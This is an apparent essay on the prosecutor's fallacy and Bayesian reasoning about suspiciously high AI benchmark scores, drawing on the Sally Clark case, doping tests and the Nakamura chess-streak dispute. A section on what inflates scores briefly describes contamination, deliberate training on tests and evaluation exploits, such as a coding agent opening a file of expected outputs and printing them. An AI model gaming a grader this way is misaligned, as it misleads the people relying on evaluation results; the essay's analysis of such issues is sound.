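# The prosecutor's fallacy and suspicious AI benchmark scores

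## The fallacy, Bayes' rule and the ways a benchmark score can be inflated

The prosecutor's fallacy, a term used in legal statistics since 1987, is the mistake of treating the probability of the evidence, given innocence, as if it were the probability of innocence, given the evidence. Critics of AI models can make this mistake with benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions or tasks that developers use to score models. Occasionally a new model scores far higher than its predecessors' results suggested it would, and critics conclude that it cheated because an honest model would almost never score so high. The premise may well be true, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Some chess players reasoned the same way about the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura's long online winning streak in 2023.

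Lawyers and statisticians first worked this out for blood types and hair samples. Applying it to benchmark scores is an analogy, and some parts fit better than others.

### The prosecutor's error and the defence lawyer's

Thompson and Schumann coined the term "prosecutor's fallacy" in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials* (1987), after one of them discussed such evidence with an experienced deputy district attorney. The prosecutor insisted that the probability of guilt is 1 minus the frequency of the matching trait. Suppose the defendant and the culprit share a blood type that 10% of people have. An innocent defendant would have a 10% chance of matching, so by this reasoning the defendant is 90% likely to be guilty.

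Their counterexample assumes that every lawyer owns a briefcase, as does one person in ten in the general population. The prosecutor's method would make a man with a briefcase 90% likely to be a lawyer. But lawyers are so rare that most people with briefcases are not lawyers. The method ignores how common lawyers are, which statisticians call the base rate or the prior. In a trial, the prior is the probability of guilt given everything known before the match. If that was 20%, the blood type raises it to 71%, well short of 90%.

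Thompson and Schumann heard the opposite error, the defence attorney's fallacy, from a defence lawyer. If only 1% of people have a certain blood type, about 10,000 people in a city of a million share it, so the argument is that a match proves almost nothing about the defendant. This overlooks that hardly any of those 10,000 were ever suspects. The match rules out 99% of the people who might have done it, but not the defendant. The AI version would be to argue that honest models often make big jumps, so a big jump is worthless as evidence. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) notes that defence lawyers have also used the prosecutor's fallacy to argue for innocence.

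Thompson and Schumann's first experiment tested how readily people fall for either. In it, 144 undergraduates read about a robbery in which the suspect's hair matched a hair from the robber's ski mask. Half of them read that an innocent suspect would have only a 2% chance of matching. The rest read that 2% of people would match, or about 20,000 in a city of a million. Both groups had the same information, but 22% of the first group put the probability of guilt at exactly 98%, the fallacious figure, compared with 4% of the second. Critics of AI scores usually use the first phrasing.

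The second experiment had a different result. In it, 73 students read one fallacious argument from each side about a suspect who shared the killer's rare blood type. Before learning of the match, a detective had thought the suspect 10% likely to be guilty. Fifty students accepted the defence argument and 21 the prosecution's; only 16 saw that both were wrong. On average, they put the probability of guilt at 28%, but the correct calculation gives 92%. The participants were students reading short written cases, so the percentages are only a rough guide. Still, people who have learned to watch for the prosecutor's fallacy may be more likely to make the defence's mistake and dismiss evidence that should change their minds.

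### Sally Clark and the missing comparison

The best-known legal example is the English case of Sally Clark, a solicitor whose baby sons died, Christopher in December 1996 and Harry in January 1998. In November 1999 a jury convicted her of murdering both. The paediatrician Roy Meadow had testified that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was about 1 in 73 million. A cot death, also called sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), is a baby's death that remains unexplained after investigation. *Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, written by the statistician Philip Dawid for her appeal, explains how Meadow got the number. A large study had put the rate of SIDS at 1 in 8,543 births in families with none of three risk factors, such as a smoker in the household, and Meadow squared that rate.

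Squaring is valid only if a first cot death leaves the risk of a second unchanged. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) objected that unknown genetic or environmental factors may well run in families, which would make a second death much more likely after a first. But correcting for this does not fix the argument. *How general is the natural frequency effect?* recalculates the probability with a second death 4.3 times as likely as the first and still gets only about 1 in 17 million, which would presumably seem damning to anyone who found 1 in 73 million damning.

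The more serious problem is that the trial gave the number without a comparable figure for double murder. Two infant deaths in one family are extremely rare whatever the cause, including murder. Dawid showed this with a deliberately spurious calculation. Of 649,489 babies born in England and Wales in 1996, 14 were later classed as murder victims in their first year. Squaring that rate gives a probability of about 1 in 2.15 billion for double murder, so the trial's reasoning would also practically rule out murder.

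The probability of murder depends on how the two rarities compare. For illustration, Dawid supposed that double SIDS occurs in 1 family in 5 million and double murder in 1 in 15 million. Among 150 million families like Clark's, one would then expect 30 to lose two babies to SIDS and 10 to lose two to murder. Her family is one of those 40, so before any medical evidence is considered, the probability of murder is 10 in 40, or a quarter, even though the odds against double SIDS are millions to one.

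In *Clark, R v* (2003), the Court of Appeal quashed Sally Clark's convictions chiefly because a pathologist had not disclosed microbiological results that pointed to a possible natural cause for Harry's death. The judges added that the 1 in 73 million figure may have had a major effect on the jury, and that if the issue had been fully argued, they would in all probability have treated the figure as a separate ground for allowing the appeal.

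### Bayes' rule in odds form

Dawid's comparison of families is an application of Bayes' rule, whose most convenient form for questions of guilt is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds of guilt are the probability of guilt divided by the probability of innocence, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the suspect is guilty, divided by its probability if the suspect is innocent. In the blood-type case, a guilty suspect is certain to match and an innocent one has a 10% chance of matching, so the ratio is 10. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by this ratio gives posterior odds of 10 to 4, which is the 71% above.

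A worked example in the University of Dundee's *Doping posterior odds* concerns cheating directly. Of 10,000 athletes, 200 dope, so the prior odds are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. A positive drug test has a likelihood ratio of 19. One test with that ratio would catch 95% of dopers and wrongly flag 5% of clean athletes, and it is easiest to follow by counting heads:

| | Athletes | Positive tests |
|---|---|---|
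| Doping | 200 | 190 |
| Clean | 9,800 | 490 |
| Total | 10,000 | 680 |

Of the 680 athletes who test positive, 190 are doping, which is 28%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the counting, since odds of 1 to 49 multiplied by 19 are 19 to 49. The test is good, and a positive result should greatly raise suspicion, from 2% to 28%, but an athlete who tests positive is still probably clean.

If half the athletes doped, the same positive result would mean a 95% chance of guilt, which is the figure someone committing the fallacy would give however many athletes doped. In effect, the prosecutor's fallacy assumes a prior of one half. A critic who says that an honest model would reach some score only once in fifty attempts has supplied the denominator of the likelihood ratio. The critic still needs the numerator, which is how often a cheating model would reach that score, and the prior odds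 of cheating.

Further evidence multiplies the odds again. Dawid supposed that the medical signs in the Clark case would appear with probability 1 in 20 after murder and 1 in 100 after SIDS, a ratio of 5. His prior odds of 1 to 3 for murder then become 5 to 3, a probability of 62.5%. He told the court that he had invented those numbers to show the method.

People who accept Bayes' rule can still reach very different estimates when they apply it to real numbers. Joyce (2002), in *Beyond reasonable doubt*, estimated that before any forensic evidence Clark was more than two-thirds likely to be innocent. Assuming that 10% of deaths recorded as SIDS are hidden homicides, the philosopher Neven Sesardic (2007), in *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?*, put the prior odds at 25 to 1 in favour of double murder. Both assumed a one in ten chance that a parent who has killed one baby will kill another. They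 disagreed about how much a first cot death raises the risk of a second. Joyce relied on an analysis that found a large increase, while Sesardic cited paediatricians who found little or none. They also disagreed about how many killings the records miss. Joyce largely accepted the official count of child murders, but Sesardic argued that a category made up of unexplained deaths is bound to include some.

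Looking at more records probably wouldn't let either settle the question of hidden killings, since a successfully concealed killing is recorded as a natural death. Benchmark scores have the same problem, because an inflated score that nobody catches stays on the leaderboard as an honest one.

### What can produce a high score

To score a model, an evaluator runs it on each benchmark item. A grader then compares the output with a reference answer or runs the model's code against tests. The score is usually the percentage of items that pass. Evaluators use the same items for every model, which makes scores comparable but also means the items can leak.

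A surprising score may reflect real ability. Models improve, sometimes abruptly, and expectations based on last year's models can be badly out of date. Chance also affects scores, because a benchmark has a limited number of items and many models give different answers when run twice. Selective reporting, in which a developer runs the test many times and publishes the best result, can make chance look like progress. If a model has a 1 in 20 chance of reaching a certain score by luck in a single run, the developer has about a 64% chance of seeing that score at least once in 20 independent runs. A reader who doesn't know about the other 19 runs will think the score more remarkable than it was.

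Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because developers train on enormous collections of web text and people post benchmark questions in forums, code repositories and papers, often with the solutions. A filter that looks for exact copies will miss a paraphrase or a translation. A developer can also put the test into the training data on purpose. Either way, the model may recall an answer instead of working it out, though a single exposure may not affect the score. Training on practice problems that only resemble the test falls outside this definition, but it can raise the score by more than it raises general ability.

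Other explanations involve the test itself. In an evaluation exploit, the model gets its score through a flaw in the test environment or the grader. For example, a coding agent might find the expected outputs in a file it was not meant to open and write a program that prints them. A grading error can inflate the score without any such behaviour from the model, because the answer key may be wrong or the grading software may accept answers it should reject.

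The accusation "it cheated" conflates several ways of inflating a score and covers at least two separate charges. Misconduct here means deliberate inflation of a score by the people who build or report on the model.

| Explanation | Contamination? | Misconduct? |
|---|---|---|
| Real ability | No | No |
| Chance | No | No |
| Accidental contamination | Yes | No |
| Deliberate training on the test | Yes | Yes |
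| Evaluation exploit | No | Only if people planned it, or knew and hid it |
| Grading error | No | Only if people knew and hid it |
| Selective reporting | No | Yes, if people meant to mislead |

A careful developer can unknowingly release a contaminated model, and misconduct can occur even when the training set is clean. Exploits are unusual because the model may have cheated, in an ordinary sense of the word, even though everyone who worked on it acted in good faith.

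Bayes' rule shows why proof of contamination does so little to establish misconduct. If accidental and deliberate contamination are equally likely to produce the observed score, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, so the score doesn't change their relative odds. If the odds were nine to one in favor of an accident before the score was known, they are still nine to one afterwards, even if it is certain that the model saw the test. The score can help distinguish the two only if deliberate training tends to produce a different pattern of results, such as a larger jump from many repetitions of the same questions. Otherwise, evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from internal messages or the testimony of people who prepared the data. Since a high score has more than two possible explanations, ruling out an honest one does not by itself show which of the others is true.

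## The chess streak and the calculation that cleared it

In November 2023 Nakamura, a five-time United States champion, won 45 games and drew one in a run of 46 on Chess.com, the most popular website for playing chess. All were blitz games, with three minutes per player for the whole game. Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, insinuated on his Chess.com blog that Nakamura might have cheated. Cheating online normally means consulting a chess program, or engine, which can now play much better than any human. In an interview on 27 November, Kramnik showed a table that put Nakamura's performance during the run at 3627, more than 300 points above his rating of about 3300.

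Nakamura replied that Kramnik had cherry-picked 46 games out of more than 3,500. Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024), in *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, concluded that both men had reasoned badly and that Nakamura was 99.6% likely to be innocent. They are probably right that he didn't cheat, but the 99.6% depends heavily on one guess about how common cheating is, and their objection to his reply is mistaken.

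In July 2026 FIDE, the International Chess Federation, banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, over his public accusations against David Navara, the late Daniel Naroditsky and other players. FIDE did not name Nakamura in its announcement. The disciplinary panel declined to judge whether Kramnik's statistical methods are sound, because he had not fully disclosed them. Kramnik appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which set a hearing for 4 December 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026). He says he is also suing FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000.

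### From a rating gap to a probability of innocence

An Elo rating estimates a chess player's strength from past results. The gap between two players' ratings gives the higher-rated player's expected score per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A gap of 400 rating points means odds of 10 to 1, or an expected score of about 0.91.

Maharaj and colleagues took the average gap between Nakamura and his opponents, 366 points, from Kramnik's figures. It gives odds of 10^(366/400), or about 8.2 to 1, which they treated as a probability of 0.8916 of winning each game. The probability of exactly 45 wins in 46 games is then

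46 × 0.8916^45 × 0.1084 ≈ 0.0286

The calculation multiplies by 46 because the one game without a win could be any of the 46. By this estimate, an honest Nakamura had about a 1 in 35 chance of such a result against these opponents, which is unusual, but less likely things often happen by chance.

The paper's prior comes from a remark by Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion and deputy president of FIDE, that the rate of online cheating must be about 1 in 10,000. The paper also assumes that Nakamura was certain to produce the streak if he cheated. It writes its ratio with innocence on top, which doesn't change the result. In the form used for blood types and doping tests, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.0286, or 35. Prior odds of 1 to 10,000 become 35 to 10,000, so the probability of guilt is 0.35% and the probability of innocence is 99.65%. With a prior of 1 in 500, the probability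 of innocence falls to 93.5%.

The assumption that a cheat was certain to produce the streak favors Kramnik, because a player with an engine can still run out of time, or use the engine only now and then. So if 0.0286 is right, the likelihood ratio is at most 35. Under the paper's own model, a player whose chance of winning is the same in every game never has more than a 37% chance of winning exactly 45 games in 46, because anyone strong enough to win 45 will often win all 46. That lowers the maximum ratio to about 13 for such a player.

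The ratio is small because Nakamura already beats almost everyone he plays without help. *A Chess Scandal Revisited II*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, argues that results can therefore barely distinguish an honest Nakamura from an assisted one. If his probability of winning honestly is 0.8916, a single win multiplies the odds that he cheated by at most 1.12, even if cheating guarantees a win. Only a very long run of such wins would raise the odds much, and a single game without a win would undo a good part of the increase.

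### How common is cheating?

Anand's figure is a weak basis for the calculation. Maharaj and colleagues read it as the share of players who cheat, but Chicago Booth's *Did a US Chess Champion Cheat?* explains that he meant the share of online games. If cheaters used an engine in only one game out of a hundred, a rate of 1 in 10,000 games would mean that about one player in a hundred cheated. The figure also does not seem to be a measurement. In a late 2022 interview carried by The Hindu, Anand said that online cheating was not rampant but that he did not know the percentage.

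Chess.com has published better numbers for Titled Tuesday, its series of prize tournaments for players with chess titles. For *Chess.com Fair Play Report*, the site's anti-cheating team built a model that predicts the results of games and used it to simulate hundreds of thousands of games. In every tournament, luck alone makes some players do much better than expected. The team counted the players who did much better than expected, subtracted the number that the simulations predicted, and divided the difference by the number of participants. This estimate of the cheating rate was almost always below 2% per tournament but generally above zero. In the year to 19 March 2024, the site closed the accounts of 1.1% of participants for cheating in Titled Tuesday.

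The two figures roughly agree, although neither is a direct count of cheats. The surplus leaves out anyone who cheats without doing better than the model predicts, and it may include honest players who have improved faster than their ratings. The closures leave out everyone the team failed to catch. But Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who has analysed suspected cheating for FIDE, reached a similar conclusion by looking at moves instead of results. His *Evidence against widespread cheating in Titled Tuesday competitions* (2024) scores the quality of play by the lower-rated player in each game on a scale where 50 is the level expected from the player's rating. If many of these players had been using engines, the averages should have been noticeably above 50, and none was. The test could not detect a handful of cheats, so its results are compatible with a cheating rate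 of 1 or 2%.

A prior of 2%, the upper end of Chess.com's estimate, is odds of 1 to 49. Multiplying by 35 gives odds of 35 to 49, or a probability of about 42% that Nakamura cheated. With Anand's guess as the prior, the same streak gave a probability of 0.35%.

The closures also give a rough idea of how strongly a surprisingly good result indicates cheating. TarjeiJS's *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday* reports the percentages for players who did and did not exceed expectations during the year. The numbers of accounts in the table are calculated from those percentages.

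| | Players | Accounts closed | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overperformed at least once | 674 | about 24 | 3.6% |
| Never overperformed | 3,666 | about 26 | 0.7% |

Overperformers were five times as likely as other players to lose their accounts, but only 3.6% of them did. Among players who lost their accounts, 49% had overperformed, compared with 15% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 3. The site may have looked harder at players with surprising results, which would exaggerate the ratio, and some of the players who kept their accounts may also have cheated. Using 3.6% as Nakamura's prior and then multiplying it by the ratio for his streak would be wrong, because the 3.6% already takes surprising results into account.

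The 2% figure is probably too high for Nakamura. It is an average over a whole field of titled players, most of them much less famous and successful. Bayesian Spectacles argues that he had little to gain from cheating and that exposure would have been disastrous for his career. He has also shown his strength over the board, where he has no engine beside him. The time control differs too, because Titled Tuesday adds a second to each player's clock after every move and the games in the streak had no increment.

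None of this gives a number for the prior. Someone who thinks that reputation makes a top player twenty times less likely to cheat would start from 0.1%, but someone else might object that a strong player who needs help only once or twice in a game is especially hard to catch. Choosing which group a suspect belongs to is often the hardest part of setting a prior, and here even good data on the larger group doesn't settle it. The grandmaster Ben Finegold tweeted that the chance that Nakamura had cheated was 0%. Maharaj and colleagues point out that this is also a mistake, because no evidence can raise a prior of zero, not even a confession.

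### How unlikely the streak was

The 1 in 35 estimate also has problems. Erik Allebest, the chief executive of Chess.com, asked the statistician Jeffrey Rosenthal to examine Nakamura's streaks and gave him the data, though Rosenthal took no payment. *An Investigation Into Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess* (Rosenthal, 2025) covered all 57,421 games Nakamura played on the site between January 2014 and July 2024. Rosenthal estimated the probability of scoring at least 45.5 in those particular 46 games at 1 in 521, about one-fifteenth of the probability Maharaj and colleagues had estimated.

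Most of the difference comes from draws. A rating gap gives an expected score, in which a draw is worth half a point, but Maharaj and colleagues used it as the probability of a win. Suppose that Nakamura draws 6% of such games, which is roughly what Rosenthal's data suggest for opponents this much weaker. An expected score of 0.89 then means that he wins only 86% of them. Their formula also allows the one game that he failed to win to be a loss, and a loss would have ruined the score of 45.5. Correcting both points gives

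0.86^46 + 46 × 0.86^45 × 0.06 ≈ 0.0041

or about 1 in 245. The first term is the chance of winning all 46 games, and the second is the chance of winning 45 and drawing one.

The rest of the difference comes from the expected scores. Rosenthal calculated each game separately instead of using the average gap. He also replaced the standard Elo formula with his own curve, fitted to 293,047 games involving seven top players, with a small allowance for the advantage of moving first. By this method, Nakamura should have scored 40.4 points in the 46 games, while the average used by Maharaj and colleagues implies 41.0. The difference of 0.6 points lowers the chance of success in each game, and that effect compounds over a long run.

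Rosenthal reran the analysis to address several objections from Kramnik. One was that the data mixed different time limits. With only three-minute games, the probability of the streak rose to 1 in 231, because the stronger player wins slightly more often in those games than in the full data. Kramnik also wanted Rosenthal to leave out Nakamura's own games when fitting the curve, in case irregular play had distorted it. That raised the probability again, to 1 in 192, so both changes made the streak look less suspicious.

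The table applies Bayes' rule to these estimates, on the assumption, also made by Maharaj and colleagues, that a cheat was certain to produce the streak. Each entry is therefore the highest probability of guilt that the two numbers allow.

| Prior probability of cheating | Streak 1 in 35 | Streak 1 in 192 | Streak 1 in 521 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.35% | 1.9% | 5% |
| 1 in 500 | 6.5% | 28% | 51% |
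| 1.1% | 28% | 68% | 85% |
| 2% | 42% | 80% | 91% |

With a prior of 2% and Rosenthal's first estimate, the odds are 521 to 49, and Nakamura looks 91% likely to be guilty. This calculation avoids the prosecutor's fallacy, since it correctly combines a likelihood ratio with a prior taken from real data. But it is still badly wrong, because it treats the 46 games as if someone had chosen them in advance. Kramnik drew attention to them because Nakamura had won nearly all of them.

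### Choosing the streak after seeing it

A selection effect is the distortion that arises when someone tests a result because it already looked extreme. Rosenthal illustrates it with coins. The chance of 12 heads in 12 tosses is 1 in 4,096, so a friend who tosses a coin 12 times and gets all heads deserves some suspicion. But a friend who tosses it 10,000 times has many chances to get 12 heads in a row. Rosenthal simulated 10,000 tosses 1,000 times, and a run of at least 12 heads appeared in 69.8% of the simulations.

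Nakamura has had even more opportunities. Rosenthal simulated 10,000 honest careers of the same length, keeping the real ratings and colours for all 57,421 games and drawing new results from his model. He looked at streaks with no losses and at most one draw. The least likely one in Nakamura's real record was a run of 41 games in March 2020, mostly against strong opponents, with a probability of 1 in 6,943. This was a different streak from the one Kramnik made famous. In 45.0% of the simulated careers, the least likely streak was at least as improbable as the March 2020 run.

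Length alone is a poor guide to how surprising a streak is. In December 2018 Nakamura won 120 of 121 games and drew the other, but his rating averaged 3,016 and his opponents' averaged 1,579, and the probability of doing that well was 12.8%. Among his streaks of 25 games or more, the one from November 2023 was only the eleventh least likely, and in 25.9% of the simulations the eleventh least likely streak was at least as improbable. When Rosenthal used only three-minute games, the November 2023 streak ranked sixth, and the sixth least likely streak was at least as improbable in 94.5% of the simulations.

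Kramnik has argued that his case rests on several streaks together. This is reasonable, because two or three unlikely runs could be much harder to explain than one. Rosenthal's simulations cover this too, because he compared the whole ranked list of streaks and not just the most improbable one. In the comparison least favourable to Nakamura, his four most improbable streaks each had a probability of 1 in 2,437 or less, and 12.3% of the simulated careers had four streaks that improbable. That is not rare enough to be surprising by the usual 5% standard, especially since it is the worst of 21 comparisons.

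Kramnik also asked why Magnus Carlsen, the top player, has so few streaks like these. Rosenthal counted 21 streaks with a probability below 1 in 200 for Nakamura and one for Carlsen. But Carlsen had played only 5,104 games on the site, fewer than a tenth of Nakamura's total, and against stronger opposition. His average rating advantage was 242 points, compared with Nakamura's 400.

The simulations assume that the games are independent once the ratings are known. Maharaj and colleagues had suggested that they are not, since players often get frustrated after a loss and play worse in the next game, which would make long runs more common and so easier to explain by luck. Rosenthal found almost no correlation between Nakamura's result in one game, relative to expectation, and his result in the next.

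A toy calculation can include selection directly in Bayes' rule. Nakamura's record contains 1,248 separate blocks of 46 games. Suppose that if he cheated, he did so throughout exactly one block, equally likely to be any of them, and that only one block contains a streak like the famous one. Cheating explains the record only if he cheated in that block, which has a probability of 1 in 1,248. Luck would produce such a streak in that block with a probability of 1 in 521. The results in the other blocks are equally likely either way, so the likelihood ratio is 521 divided by 1,248, or about 0.42, and a 2% prior probability of cheating falls to less than 1%.

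The ratio is below 1 because an honest player would be expected to produce two or three such blocks by luck. The calculation simplifies Nakamura's real record, in which streaks vary in length and can begin at any game, so the result of less than 1% is not an estimate of the probability that he cheated. It shows how much the search matters, since allowing for it takes the same streak and the same prior from 91% to below 1%. If somebody had a separate reason to suspect those particular games, such as a witness who saw an engine on his screen that day, the other 1,247 blocks would no longer matter. The same problem arises when critics pick out the most surprising result from many AI models and benchmarks.

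Rosenthal's simulations show that luck is enough to explain the streaks, but they could easily miss a single dishonest session. A player who cheated for one afternoon in ten years would add perhaps one unlikely streak to a record that already contains plenty of them, so the comparison would hardly change.

### The likelihood principle

Maharaj and colleagues make no correction for selection. They argue that Nakamura's complaint about cherry-picking violates the likelihood principle, which holds that the evidence in a set of data depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes the data actually observed. Under this principle, the rule for deciding when to stop collecting data is usually irrelevant. The same data provide the same evidence whether an investigator stopped after proving the point or after running out of money.

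Bayesian Spectacles' *A Chess Scandal Revisited* accepts the principle but denies that it applies here. Its example is a coin that lands heads nine times and then tails. If *h* is the probability of heads, the probability of this result is proportional to *h*^9 × (1 − *h*) whether the experimenter planned to toss the coin ten times or to stop at the first tail, so the comparison between a fair coin and a biased one is the same. What the experimenter would have done after a different result is irrelevant because that result did not occur.

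Nakamura really played his other games, so their results are observed data, and nothing in the likelihood principle permits ignoring them. Doing so is like picking ten suspicious tosses out of a much longer series and throwing away the rest. The blog also objects that this uses the same data twice, first to find a suspicious run and then to confirm that it is suspicious. It gives investigators three honest options, which are to analyse all the games, to give a very good reason why Nakamura would have cheated only during the streak, or to treat the streak as a hunch and test it on other games.

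Bayesian Spectacles is right about this, and the principle supports Nakamura because it requires using everything that was observed. Stopping rules and selection are easy to confuse because both involve choices by the investigator, but only selection removes collected data from the analysis because of how it turned out. Ignoring selection made Nakamura look more suspicious, so the mistake did not help Maharaj and colleagues reach their verdict of innocence.

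When Kramnik protested that he had identified several streaks, the blog agreed that it was odd for Maharaj and colleagues to analyse only one. But adding more selected streaks does not solve the problem, because anyone who tosses a fair coin for long enough and keeps only the runs of five or more tails will collect many unlikely runs.

Nakamura's reply also has limits. Cherry-picking is a reason to discount a streak, sometimes to almost nothing, but it is not evidence of innocence, because a player who did cheat in 46 games could make the same complaint. Learning more requires evidence other than the results that prompted the accusation.

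### What the moves show

If a player uses an engine, their moves should resemble the engine's, and one can check this without counting wins. Regan (2023), in *Have I Been Cheating at Wordle?*, compared Nakamura's moves during the streak with the choices of several chess programs. He reported the agreement as *z*-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a result is above or below the expected result for a player of that rating. The scores for the 46 games were between 0.6 and 1.7. Honest players exceed 0.6 about 27% of the time and 1.7 about 4% of the time, so even the highest score is unremarkable for a set of games that somebody selected for their results.

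Regan then added the next six games, which Nakamura played against his last opponent from the streak and two of which he lost. Regan considers adding these games the least a responsible analyst should do, since the streak ends where it does only because Nakamura stopped winning. With them included, the *z*-scores fell to between −0.20 and 0.5, which is about average. A newer version of the test, which gives more weight to positions where more is at stake, produced somewhat higher scores for the streak, but still far below what Regan would accept as evidence of cheating.

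He also estimated how well both sides had played, in rating points. Nakamura played 50 to 75 points above his expected level, which is nearly within the margin of error, while his opponents played more than 200 points below theirs. On these estimates, the effective rating gap was 500 to 600 points. Putting 550 into the formula that Maharaj and colleagues used raises the probability that an honest player would have such a streak from 0.0286 to 0.29.

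That last figure should be treated with caution, because it is based on the quality of play in the same games it is meant to explain, and losing players tend to look bad on measures of this kind. But the pattern is still informative. If Nakamura had been using an engine, we would expect his own moves to be much better than usual and his opponents to play more or less normally. Regan found weak play from his opponents, which is what we would expect if Nakamura had simply been lucky.

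This evidence is more useful than another calculation about the length of the streak, because it could have counted against Nakamura. *Z*-scores of 4 or 5 would have been very hard to explain away, even after allowing for selection. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a grandmaster who consulted an engine for one critical move in each game might leave the averages almost unchanged. Regan's newer test should be better at detecting this, but he does not say how often it would succeed.

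### A cheat whose rating is already inflated

The calculations based on game results all take Nakamura's rating as given, and Rosenthal points out that this limits what they can show. Someone who cheated steadily in every game would gain a very high rating, which would predict long winning streaks, so a study of streaks would not reveal the cheating. A player who cheated in every second game would also escape detection, because losses in the honest games would keep breaking up the streaks. An honest player who suddenly improved, however, could produce several streaks that looked impossible for someone with the old rating.

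A player who cheats steadily and an honest player with the same rating are about equally likely to produce Nakamura's streaks. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore close to 1, and Rosenthal's results are almost no help in telling which kind of player Nakamura is. Leaving his games out of the curve, as Kramnik asked, does not fix this, because the simulations still use his rating to predict each result. Rosenthal did not investigate whether that rating was inflated.

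Testing for steady cheating requires a measure of strength that the cheating could not have affected. Regan used FIDE ratings from over-the-board play in his study of Titled Tuesday so that inflated online ratings would not mask cheating. For Nakamura, the best evidence of this kind is his long record against the world's strongest players in person, including at fast time limits. Bayesian Spectacles concedes that its argument would have a problem if he had only ever played online, since he might then have had assistance in every game we had seen.

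## How surprising a score jump is if the model is honest

Nakamura had played tens of thousands of games on Chess.com, so Rosenthal could use his rating to estimate what he would score against any opponent if he played honestly. A new AI model has no such record. Its developer has usually changed the training data, the training method or the size of the model since the last release, so the previous model's scores only show what a similar model could do. Anyone who calls a score too good to be true therefore has to forecast what the model would have scored honestly, and the likely error in that forecast often matters more than anything else in the calculation.

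### Fifteen points above the forecast

Suppose that forecasters expect a new model to answer 60% of a benchmark's 500 questions correctly, and it answers 75%. If its true ability is exactly 60%, luck gives the score a standard deviation of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. The score is then 6.8 standard deviations too high, a *z*-score of 6.8, and an honest model would do this well less than once in a hundred billion attempts.

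But the 60% was only a forecast. Suppose that the errors of such forecasts have a standard deviation of 8 points. Forecast error and sampling error are independent, so they combine as

√(8² + 2.2²) ≈ 8.3

and *z* falls to 15 / 8.3, or 1.8. An honest model would beat its forecast by this much about once in 28 times. Even if a cheating model were certain to reach 75%, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 28, slightly less than the 35 that Maharaj and colleagues' figures gave for Nakamura's streak.

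| Standard deviation of forecast error | *z* | Chance that an honest model scores 75% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 6.8 | less than 1 in 100 billion |
| 4 points | 3.3 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 8 points | 1.8 | 1 in 28 |
| 14 points | 1.1 | 1 in 7 |

A longer test barely changes how surprising the jump is. With 5,000 questions, the sampling error shrinks to 0.7 points, but if the forecast is still uncertain by 8 points, the chance of an honest model making such a jump only falls from 1 in 28 to 1 in 32.

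The table also assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, in which very large misses almost never happen. If they instead follow a curve with the same median error but heavier tails, such as Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom, the 1 in 2,000 in the second row becomes about 1 in 60. A critic who quotes odds of millions to one against an honest score is usually relying on the normal curve's thin tails. Few people have checked enough forecasts to know whether the real tails are that thin.

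### Predicting a score from other scores

An error of about 8 points is realistic for a model with a few known scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model account for most of the variation. The first roughly measures general capability. The second separates kinds of task, with coding and long documents towards one end and competition mathematics and web search towards the other. The paper's program, BenchPress, estimates both numbers from a model's known scores and uses them to predict the rest.

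BenchPress works with the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, because scores bunch together near 0% and 100%. Going from 60% to 75% doubles those odds, while going from 80% to 95% multiplies them by almost five, so how much a 15-point gain represents depends on the starting score.

One of their experiments closely matches a critic's situation on release day. For each of 27 models, they trained BenchPress only on models released earlier, gave it a few of the new model's scores and had it predict the rest. The typical model had a median error of 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. If the errors were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be about one and a half times the median, or roughly 14 points with one known score and 7 with five. The errors for five and ten known scores are understated because the calculation counts each known score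 as a prediction with no error.

The errors also vary widely between models. BenchPress does best when the data include recent models and at least one whose scores closely track the new model's. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that it cannot reliably predict a model's scores without such a match. A model that differs sharply from its predecessors is likely to lack one, so the forecast is least reliable in the cases most likely to lead to an accusation. A surprising score means more when the data are good. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a second program to estimate how reliable each prediction was, and among the fifth rated most reliable, the median error was only 1.83 points. A 15-point miss on one of those would deserve an investigation.

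Part of a surprising score may come from how the test was run. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that scores can differ by 1 to 3 points between repeated runs with identical prompts. They also note that changing the harness, the software that poses the questions and collects the answers, can move a score by more than 5 points. A critic who compares a developer's figure with a forecast built from other people's runs may be measuring the difference between harnesses.

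Language models can make these forecasts too, but their training data may already contain the scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the scores of five similar models and asked it to predict a missing one. Its median error was 3.50 points when it could see the names of the models and benchmarks and 4.70 when it could not. The names may have helped it recall published results. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) provides similar evidence. On seven benchmarks older than its training cutoff, Claude Opus 5.5's estimates explained 50 to 89% of the true differences in accuracy between systems. On eight newer benchmarks, its estimates without sample questions ranked the systems little better than sorting them by release date did.

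Intuition is a poor guide to what score to expect. In a small study in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), seven PhD students in language processing and machine learning each predicted 20 scores from descriptions of the tasks. They were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 21.7 if they had guessed the mean every time. A critic who can check similar models' results should do better, but someone who just feels that a score is 15 points too high is claiming more precision than these students had.

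### When the baseline is contaminated

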